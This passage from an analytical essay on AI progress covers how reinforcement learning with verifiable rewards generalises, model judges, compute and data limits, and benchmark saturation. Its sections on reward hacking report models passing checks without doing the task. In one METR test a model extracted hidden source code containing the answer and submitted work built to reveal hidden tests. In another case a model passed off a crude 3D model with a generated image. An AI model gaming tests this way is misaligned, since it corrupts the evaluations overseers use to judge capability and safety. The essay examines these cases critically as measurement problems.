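| After mathematics | 22.9% | 62.5% | 32.2% |
| After other subjects | 21.7% | 62.3% | 32.6% |

MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are multiple-choice tests covering many academic subjects. The choice of practice questions made little difference to the model's results. Both kinds of training more likely brought out knowledge the model already had than taught it to reason in a way that works everywhere, since mathematics problems can't have taught it much biology. They may have done so partly by getting it to finish its answers in the expected form. All the questions had short, known answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about essays or designs. Training on one kind of task can also make a model worse at another, as happened when mathematics training made Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model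 worse at using tools.

Results from the leading companies suggest wider transfer, but outsiders can't tell what causes it. In July 2025, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The problems require written proofs, which three former medallists graded. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports OpenAI's claim that this was a general reasoning model with no specific olympiad training. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that olympiad training was practical, because nobody could hire enough people to grade the proofs. OpenAI may have found a way to grade proofs automatically, but it kept its method secret.

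Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model improved even on tasks it had never explicitly trained on. The tests were Anthropic's own, and a better base model could also explain the improvement.

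### Rubrics and model judges

When no program can check the result, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model score each attempt against it. The total score becomes the reward, and the rest of GRPO stays the same. For an explanation of opportunity cost, the criteria might be a correct definition, a suitable example, a contrast with money spent, and a length under 200 words. Suppose each criterion is worth 0.25, and four attempts meet one, two, two and three of them. Their rewards are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, and their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A verifier that required all four criteria would have failed every attempt, so the model would have learned nothing from the group.

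A fixed rubric becomes less useful once most attempts satisfy it. Scale AI therefore proposes dynamic rubrics, which gain new criteria during training as a grader compares the model's outputs. The company reports that these work better than fixed rubrics written by people, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest in training environments.

The published figures on model judges are less encouraging. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge built for the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a collection of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. The automated judge opened both sets of files and made the same comparison. Its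 designers set its threshold so that it matched the human acceptance rate of 3.3% on four earlier models, then tried it on two newer ones:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge passed, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 projects it passed. These minimums assume that the judge passed every project people accepted. A company that used this judge as a verifier would mostly be rewarding bad work.

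The judge did rank the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. GRPO compares attempts with one another, so a judge that scores them all too high could still be useful. But the attempts in a group all come from the same model, so telling them apart is harder than telling a weak model from a strong one.

### Rewards from the model's own probabilities

Xiao and colleagues do without a separate judge. Their method assumes a reference answer, and measures whether the reasoning that leads to the model's answer also makes the reference answer likely. The model writes several solutions, s₁, s₂ and so on. The reward for answer a, given reference answer a*, is

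reward(a) = Σ_j P(a | s_j) · P(a* | s_j) / Σ_j P(a | s_j)

This is the average probability of the reference answer, with most weight on the solutions that make answer a likely. Take the question about quantum physics, and suppose the model has written two solutions:

| | After solution 1 | After solution 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "No" (the reference) | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | 0.30 | 0.01 |
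| Probability of "Yes" | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The long correct answer earns (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.05) / 0.31 = 0.58, while "Yes" earns 0.06. In a real case from training with a reference answer of 14, the answer 14 earned 0.752, 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned almost nothing.

Training on the non-mathematical questions raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 30.8% to 48.7% with this reward, 47.6% with a rule-based verifier and 46.5% with exact matching. The choice of verifier therefore made much less difference than the training itself. The new reward also increased training time from 54.7 to 67.4 hours.

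The method suits short answers best. If a model gives each token of a 500-token reference essay a probability of 80%, the whole essay has a probability of about 10^−48, and a good essay with different wording would get almost no reward. Related methods adjust for length, but they still need someone to supply a good reference.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A developer can also reward progress within an attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time almost never completes a 100-step task, but it completes the first ten steps 35% of the time. If the developer rewards it at that point, it can start learning almost immediately.

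It is hard to judge whether an individual step was good. Researchers once saw process reward models, which score each step, as the most promising route for mathematics and code. According to Lambert's Interconnects essay, simpler methods that reward only the final result prevailed. These methods may not be enough for long tasks, because they work only if the model sometimes reaches the final result. Software projects have natural milestones, such as a program that compiles or a module that passes its tests. Research projects have fewer, and an apparent dead end may turn out to be the most useful step.

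### Passing the check without doing the task

A verifier checks a substitute for what the developer wants, such as passing tests in place of a working program, or a judge's score in place of a satisfied client. An attempt that passes the check without doing the task still gets the full reward, so training makes similar attempts more common. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intent to cheat, as long as the model occasionally finds the shortcut by chance.

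The problem is worst on the hardest tasks. Suppose a verifier accepts every good attempt and also 2% of the bad ones:

| Share of attempts that do the task | Share of rewarded attempts that did the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

A model trained with a verifier that works well on easy tasks can still learn mostly shortcuts on difficult ones, which are the tasks it has most to learn from. Its score from the verifier may keep rising as this happens, so the gains from RLVR could run out without any sign of it in a company's training curves.

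One RLI project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, untextured 3D model and used an image generator to make a realistic picture. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether reinforcement learning encouraged this, but a judge that looked only at the picture would have rewarded it. Detecting the mismatch required opening the 3D file. The Center for AI Safety points out that current models are weak at operating 3D software, so a model judging the work has the same weakness as the model that produced it. Better models should be better judges, but they may also find shortcuts that are harder to detect.

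Developers can fix flaws they find in a verifier, keep some tests hidden from the model, or have people inspect a sample of its work. These measures cost money and catch only some of the shortcuts that models take. Such shortcuts are also a safety problem, because developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, has caught models cheating in its tests.

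### What training environments might cost

An environment packages a task with the files and software a model needs and a way to score the result. Companies publish little about what they pay for environments, but Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) gives a rough idea of the cost for professional work. Its organisers collected 550 projects from freelancers and kept 240. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and was worth $632.60. At that price, 17,000 projects, as many as the questions in the DAPO training set, would cost about $11 million, which a company that spends $500 million on a training run can afford.

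Attempting and grading such projects would cost much more. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 of model use per project, and $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. At $50 each, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts would have cost $265 million, instead of about $202,000 in chip time. This estimate is too high, because $50 was a limit and a company running its own model wouldn't pay retail prices. Human grading would be even harder. At half an hour per attempt, it would take about 1,300 people working full-time for a year. Large-scale RLVR on such projects would therefore need either a reliable automatic grader or algorithms that learn from far fewer attempts.

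### Freelance work

The RLI is a useful test of how far progress extends beyond checkable tasks, because people judge the results. When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best system automated six of 240 projects (2.5%). *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the latest figures, which come from Anthropic's comparisons.

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
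| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

A rise from six projects to about 99 in just over a year is strong evidence that progress is not confined to mathematics and code. It is weaker evidence that RLVR caused the rise, because the companies also improved their base models and other training. The evaluators also gave newer models better test conditions, including professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until the first had fixed it.

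Whether models succeeded depended more on the kind of work than on its length. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that would take a professional longer. Models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding jobs that would take a person hours.

All the projects came with a complete brief, and the organisers excluded work that involved talking to the client. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) concludes that even high scores on such tests wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions. Epoch AI has tried models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria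 on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Professional tests with detailed criteria show faster improvement. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. A submission has to meet every requirement in the brief, and a single invented citation reduces its score to zero. This suggests that parts of legal work are easier to check than they look, though someone still has to write the requirements.

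### Mathematics beyond the answer key

Research mathematics has no answer key, but a computer can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, organised into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that most results took about three hours of computing at ChatGPT Pro settings. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions.

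The machine checks covered only part of the collection. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal version. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Independent mathematicians still have to establish how many of the rest are correct, new and important.

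The release is strong evidence that AI can go well beyond problems with known answers, but it also shows the limits of a verifier. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but not that it is clear or worth knowing, and mathematicians need both to build on a result.

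Formal checking may also come to take less work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The proof was already known, so the model's achievement was to translate it into a form that a proof checker can read. Most of mathematics needs only this translation before it can be checked in the same way. Few other subjects have an equivalent of the proof checker.

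### What would show wide generalisation

None of these results isolates the effect of RLVR. A convincing experiment would train two copies of a frontier base model in the same way, except that only one would also receive extensive RLVR on mathematics and code. Judges who didn't know which model had done the work would then assess new projects in unrelated fields, such as design, teaching and business strategy. If the RLVR copy did much better in most of these fields, and its lead kept growing with more RL compute, RLVR would generalise widely. If its lead in mathematics kept growing while its other work stayed the same, RLVR would be a specialised tool.

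The leading companies could run this experiment, and may already have done so privately. If transfer proved weak, they could still extend RLVR one field at a time, wherever they could build a grader good enough to train against. Progress would then be uneven, and its pace would depend on how quickly they built those graders.

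## Will data, chips and money for larger models run short?

If graders for new kinds of work come slowly, a company can still try to improve its base model by making it larger. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, halving the remaining gap in loss takes about 49 times the compute, so the second link of the hypothesis depends on how often companies can afford to increase compute that much. The fullest case for a slowdown made in 2025 is *Slowdown After 2028* by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. He argues that money and text will both run short around the end of the decade.

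### The cost of the next training system

Nesov compares the machines behind the largest pretraining runs:

| Year | Nvidia chips | Computing power (FLOP per second) | Training run (FLOP) | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 | 7.2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 | not given |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 | 10^20 | 3 × 10^26 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^27 | $22–28 billion |
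| 2028, on trend | not given | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^28 | $140 billion |

The 2026 system is OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas. The training figures assume that each machine runs for about three and a half months at 40% of its peak speed. Computing power grew about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Part of this growth came from cheaper computation, as each dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computation as the year before. The rest came from spending, which grew about 2.35-fold a year between the 2024 and 2026 systems.

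If spending kept rising at that rate, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov calls borderline plausible. The 2030 system would cost about $770 billion, and he doubts anyone would pay for it unless AI had become far more capable by then. Compute would have grown about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028. Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as it gets cheaper, about 1.4 times a year, so another 2,000-fold increase would take some 22 years, until about 2050.

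That date depends heavily on the growth rate after 2028:

| Annual growth in compute after 2028 | Years to grow another 2,000-fold | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times | 27 | 2055 |
| 1.4 times (Nesov's essay) | 22–23 | about 2050 |
| 1.55 times (revised estimate) | 17 | 2045 |
| 2 times | 11 | 2039 |
| 3.55 times (the 2022–2026 pace) | 6 | 2034 |

The lowest rate follows from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which estimates that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Chips have also become faster by calculating with less precise numbers, but Epoch AI thinks developers have little left to gain from that.

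The revised estimate came from the discussion under Nesov's essay. One commenter based an estimate on supply, guessing that chip production would grow 1.3 times a year and that the chips would improve 1.2 times a year. Nesov got nearly the same answer from spending. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could spend about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. Similar growth from the 2028 peak would multiply spending by about 1.1 each year, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. Nesov imagines a painful contraction in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower base, rather than smooth growth.

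Other commenters pointed to Nvidia's large profit margin, which competition could reduce. Nesov calculates that this would bring a one-time saving of at most about 60% of a system's cost, equal to 2.8 years of progress at the slower rate. A more pessimistic objection is that if chip sales stopped growing, chipmakers' research budgets would probably stop growing too, and computation might no longer get 1.4 times cheaper each year.

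Nesov doesn't particularly expect this future, but he says he can't confidently rule it out. It would require RLVR to fail to work at scale and no other transformative advance to arrive before 2045.

### What companies had built by late 2026

So far, construction has stayed close to Nesov's path, on which the 2026 system has the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI, which tracks individual data centres, estimated that Abilene had the equivalent of about 510,000 in May 2026 and projected a million by November. In that month the site could draw about 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), slightly more than San Diego uses on average.

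A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is first in the same ranking. Amazon owns it, Anthropic uses it, and it can draw 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI puts its cost at around $35 billion, somewhat more than Nesov's figure for Abilene. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), may be larger. Epoch AI's ranking lists it at 946 megawatts, but another Epoch AI estimate is 1,246.

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year, compared with 3.55 in Nesov's trend. Epoch AI projects that the largest site at the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion, will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That is a little below the roughly 4.8 million that growth at Nesov's rate from Abilene's completion would give. To hold his 2028 system of 15 million, the largest site would then have to quadruple within a year. Companies could instead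 train one model across several sites.

A company with a large data centre may not use all of it for one training run. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Companies also sometimes choose a smaller run. Epoch AI thinks the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, probably because a larger run would have taken longer and OpenAI didn't want to fall behind competitors.

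The largest training run in Epoch AI's public estimates is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an eighth of what Nesov expected a 2026 system to make possible. Companies have not disclosed the training compute of their closed 2026 models, and outside figures are guesses based on the chips the companies probably had. Outsiders can see the data centers in satellite images, but they can't tell whether pretraining has grown as quickly as the buildings have.

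### Chips, memory and electricity

Leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the world's production of it. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023. It sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025.

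OpenAI could do this because it started with a small share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that they could grow only about as fast as the world's supply, unless the industry more than doubled its spending every year.

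The supply of chips depends on whichever component is scarcest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how the bottleneck has moved:

- In late 2024 and early 2025, chipmakers ran short of advanced packaging, the process that joins processors to memory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity, and the shortage eased.
- High-bandwidth memory became the main constraint in 2025. Its three makers have sold nearly everything they can produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.
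- Advanced processors may come next. The four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid phone and PC makers for more. That becomes harder as AI's share grows.

New factories could relieve all of these shortages, but someone has to decide years in advance to build them. An analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware complained that "nobody's scaling up" capacity for wafers or the substrates that chips sit on.

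Epoch AI has estimated how these delays lengthen as projects grow:

| Main constraint | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
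| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year of lead time. Investors will probably want to see what one system earns before they pay for one ten times as large, so the delays add up. Epoch AI's trend had pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but allowing for lead times moves that to about 2035. Compute growth would therefore slow even if investors remained optimistic. This is a best guess, and some builders are much faster than average. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days.

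Electricity is another reason to expect slower growth. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but the industry adds computing capacity faster than that, so it needs more power. OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach 17 gigawatts at the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, so the company may be planning for slower growth. Quartz (2026) reports that all the projects planned worldwide at the start of 2026 could add just over 20 gigawatts, if the grid can deliver the power.

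### Running short of text

A company with more compute also needs more text, because model size and data should grow together. Nesov argues that text will run out sooner than Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter suggests, mainly because of the sparse design of recent models. A sparse model, usually a "mixture of experts" like DeepSeek's base model, uses only some of its parameters for each token, while a dense model uses them all. Sparse models need less compute to reach the same loss, but making the best use of that compute takes more text per active parameter. Nesov cites measurements from January 2025 showing that a model with an eighth of its parameters active needs about three times as much text per active parameter as a dense model, and one with a thirty-second active needs about six times as much.

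He starts from a ratio of 40 tokens per parameter, which Meta measured for a dense Llama 3 model, so the sparser design would need 240. Compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so the ideal number of tokens is √(compute × ratio / 6). For the 2026 system this is √(4 × 10^27 × 240 / 6), or 400 trillion.

| Share of parameters active | Tokens per active parameter | 2026-scale run | 2028-scale run |
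|---|---|---|---|
| All (dense) | 40 | 160 trillion | 580 trillion |
| 1 in 8 | 120 | 280 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
| 1 in 32 | 240 | 400 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

Starting from Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would lower all of these figures by only 29%.

Developers have disclosed much smaller datasets, with 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including low-quality text that developers filter out. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports Epoch AI's estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that models would use them up between 2026 and 2032.

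Developers can train on the same text more than once. In experiments from 2023 that Nesov cites, training on a dataset about five times worked nearly as well as training once on five times as much text, and further passes helped somewhat up to about 15. With five passes, the sparsest 2026 design would need 80 trillion different tokens, twice the largest disclosed dataset. The 2028 version would need 280 trillion, more than that entire unfiltered archive.

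One commenter doubts that five passes would work as well at this scale, because the experiments used fewer than a trillion tokens. A collection 40 times as large explains the same ideas in many different wordings, so even one pass may repeat ideas many times. But developers can repeat some data more than the rest. In the same experiments, two passes over the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia worked better than one pass over the whole.

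A company that runs out of text can also train a larger model on what it has. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of the extra cost. Halving Chinchilla's gap above the loss floor three times, to about 0.020, ideally takes 28 trillion parameters and 410 trillion tokens. With less text, a dense model would need:

| Tokens available, counting useful repeats | Parameters | Compute relative to the ideal |
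|---|---|---|
| 410 trillion | 28 trillion | 1 |
| 200 trillion | 71 trillion | 1.2 times |
| 100 trillion | 470 trillion | 4 times |
| 40 trillion | no size is enough | – |

These numbers lie far outside the range of the original experiments, and models that large would be very expensive to run. Still, the numbers suggest that a moderate shortage of text wastes little compute, while no amount of compute can make up for a severe shortage.

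Models could also write some of the missing text. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on an earlier version's correct answers, and a commenter on Nesov's essay proposes doing something similar in pretraining. A model trained with RLVR would write a very large number of correct solutions, and the developer would pretrain a new base model on them and then run RLVR again.

The cycle depends on verifiers, so it suits mathematics and programming best. Training indiscriminately on a model's own output makes the next model worse. The commenter acknowledges that even with verification, the gains might level off after a few rounds, and offers no evidence that the cycle works at the scale of hundreds of trillions of tokens.

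Nesov expects companies to spend some of their spare compute on video. Another commenter, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, points out that video is much harder to predict than text. A language model chooses the next token from tens of thousands of possibilities, whereas the number of possible next frames is astronomically large. Models may need a different way of learning from video before it can replace text as training data, and it isn't clear how much training on video would improve their writing or programming.

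### How much better algorithms can offset

Better algorithms can make up for some of the shortage of chips and text, but it is unclear how much. Bengio and colleagues cite yearly efficiency gains of 2 to 6 times, while other estimates range from about 3 to 60 times.

Much of this spread comes from measuring different things. A low estimate may come from comparing how much compute old and new methods need to reach the same pretraining loss. The highest estimates come from tracking how quickly newer, cheaper models match the test scores of an older leading model. This second measure also includes gains from better data, later stages of training and distillation from stronger models. A company trying to build the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from, so it can't expect all of those savings.

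The effect of slower compute growth depends on which figure is closest. Suppose growth in compute falls from 3.55 to 1.55 times a year. Multiplying it by the algorithmic gain gives the growth in "effective compute", and the pace of progress is then the number of tenfold increases per year:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Effective growth before | Effective growth after | New pace as a share of the old |
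|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 times | 1.55 times | 35% |
| 3 times | 10.7 times | 4.7 times | 65% |
| 3 times, falling to 1.7 | 10.7 times | 2.7 times | 42% |
| 60 times | 213 times | 93 times | 85% |

Algorithmic progress could also slow, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. One commenter on Nesov's essay guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve after two or three years. At half the rate, a yearly gain of 3 times would fall to about 1.7 times.

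Progress continues in all of these cases. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, since a constant budget still adds chips every year, the chips improve, and companies can train new models on the machines they have. But a lasting fall to 42% of the earlier pace would be a stall, though a fall to 85% might be hard to notice. The size of the fall depends largely on how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute, and researchers can do little more than guess at that.

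## Do the measurements to late 2026 show a slowdown?

The main public measurements of leading models do not show a slowdown up to November 2026. If RLVR's gains were running out and larger models were failing to compensate, each new generation would improve by less than the one before, but the broadest index has kept rising at a steady or slightly increasing rate. The main arguments for a slowdown are that models do much worse on hard-to-score work than their test results suggest, and that each improvement is becoming more expensive.

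### Earlier announcements of a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that making models larger would not give them reliable reasoning. The title was a poor forecast of the next few years. GPT-4 came out a year later and did far better than its predecessors on most tests. But it didn't refute his whole argument, because he was mainly concerned with reliability, and language models still make basic mistakes.

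The next warnings came from inside the industry. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. It cost far more to use than GPT-4o, yet did worse at competition mathematics than o3-mini, a small model trained to reason.

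These reports may well have been right that pretraining alone was giving poor value at the time, but they were a bad guide to overall progress because OpenAI had already announced o1 and the other companies were about to adopt RLVR.

GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025 because they had expected another leap like the one to GPT-4. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonably good arguments that larger RL runs would make progress much faster that year. He found that progress on software tasks was probably somewhat faster than its historical rate, without very large jumps, so a model can be on trend even if it disappoints people.

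These predictions failed, but that is only moderate evidence against the next one. Progress continued after 2024 partly because companies had a new method ready, and under the hypothesis they won't have one ready this time.

### A steady index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. It has to do so because no single test is hard enough for the best models and easy enough for the old ones. In essence, the index assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

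score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)/s))

Here, s sets how gradually scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on that test. Fitting this formula to many models and tests at once puts all the models' abilities on the same scale, even if two models never took the same test.

| Model | Released | Index | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
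| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

The last column depends on the choice of models. Epoch AI fits a trend to all the record-setting models and finds that the rate nearly doubled in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The difference is too small to count as a slowdown, and the rate in the year to September 2026 was slightly above both estimates.

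RLVR may explain much of the higher rate, since the increase came in the year the method arrived. If the one-time surge in RL compute were the whole explanation, progress would later slow to the old rate of about 8 points a year, leaving models ahead of the old trend. Progress had not slowed to that rate by September 2026.

The index covers only what benchmarks can test, and a point has no fixed meaning outside those benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions a rule of thumb that 5 points correspond to a doubling in the length of tasks a model completes 80% of the time. At 14 to 15 points a year, task length would double about every four months. He thinks this badly overstates what models can do in real work.

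### What a test can measure before and after it saturates

The formula also explains why a single benchmark is a poor measure of pace. Take a test with a difficulty of 150 and an s of 5, and a series of models that improves by exactly 15 points every year:

| Year | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 135 | 5% |
| 2 | 150 | 50% |
| 3 | 165 | 95% |
| 4 | 180 | 99.8% |

Progress continued at the same pace throughout, even though the scores hardly changed in the first year, then rose steeply, and levelled off in the fourth year. If the pace had halved in the fourth year, the final score would have been 98.9%, and if it had doubled, the score would have been almost 100%. A test with 43 problems can't distinguish these cases, because one problem is worth 2.3 points.

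FrontierMath Tier 4 is a real test of about that size, made up of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems across FrontierMath, so part of the increase may come from the repairs, since a model can match a wrong answer key only by luck. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, so its scores can no longer show whether progress is slowing down or speeding up.

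ARC-AGI-3 took even less time. The test puts a model in unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, and the model has to work out the rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% in March 2026, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in September. GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score in the foundation's standard software. On the same day, it scored 99.9% in software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Both results are valid, but only the standard one is suitable for measuring a trend. Comparing July's 30.2% with September's 99.9% would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the software.

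High scores can also reflect familiarity with the test. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) lists as its first finding that AI capability "is not plateauing". It cites a rise from 60% to nearly 100% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports on which R1 scored 49.2%. OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, and reported in February 2026 that at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A near-perfect score may therefore partly reflect memorisation.

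### Longer tasks, and models that cheat

To measure progress, METR gives models software tasks that people have also done and fits a curve relating each model's success to the time the tasks took people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, GPT-5's was 214 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR later lowered recent values by up to 20% after fixing its method, but this makes little difference to growth this large.

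The doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Estimates made during 2026 were mostly around four months. In Hobbs and colleagues' slowdown scenario, by contrast, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.

METR's chart became less useful during 2026 because the models became too capable for its tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. Few of the tasks take a person that long, so the estimate depends on extending a curve past most of the data.

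Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) detected more of it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it submitted intermediate work designed to reveal the hidden tests. Depending on how METR scored such attempts, the model's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. At four months per doubling, that is about a year and a half of progress, far more than any slowdown one might hope to detect in a single year.

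METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on tests of public models' capabilities relevant to AI research, and warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's article on the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

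This gap would be expected if RLVR works best where a program can check the answer. It doesn't establish that judgement has stopped improving. To test that, METR would have to repeat the same tasks on later models.

### Success on real research work

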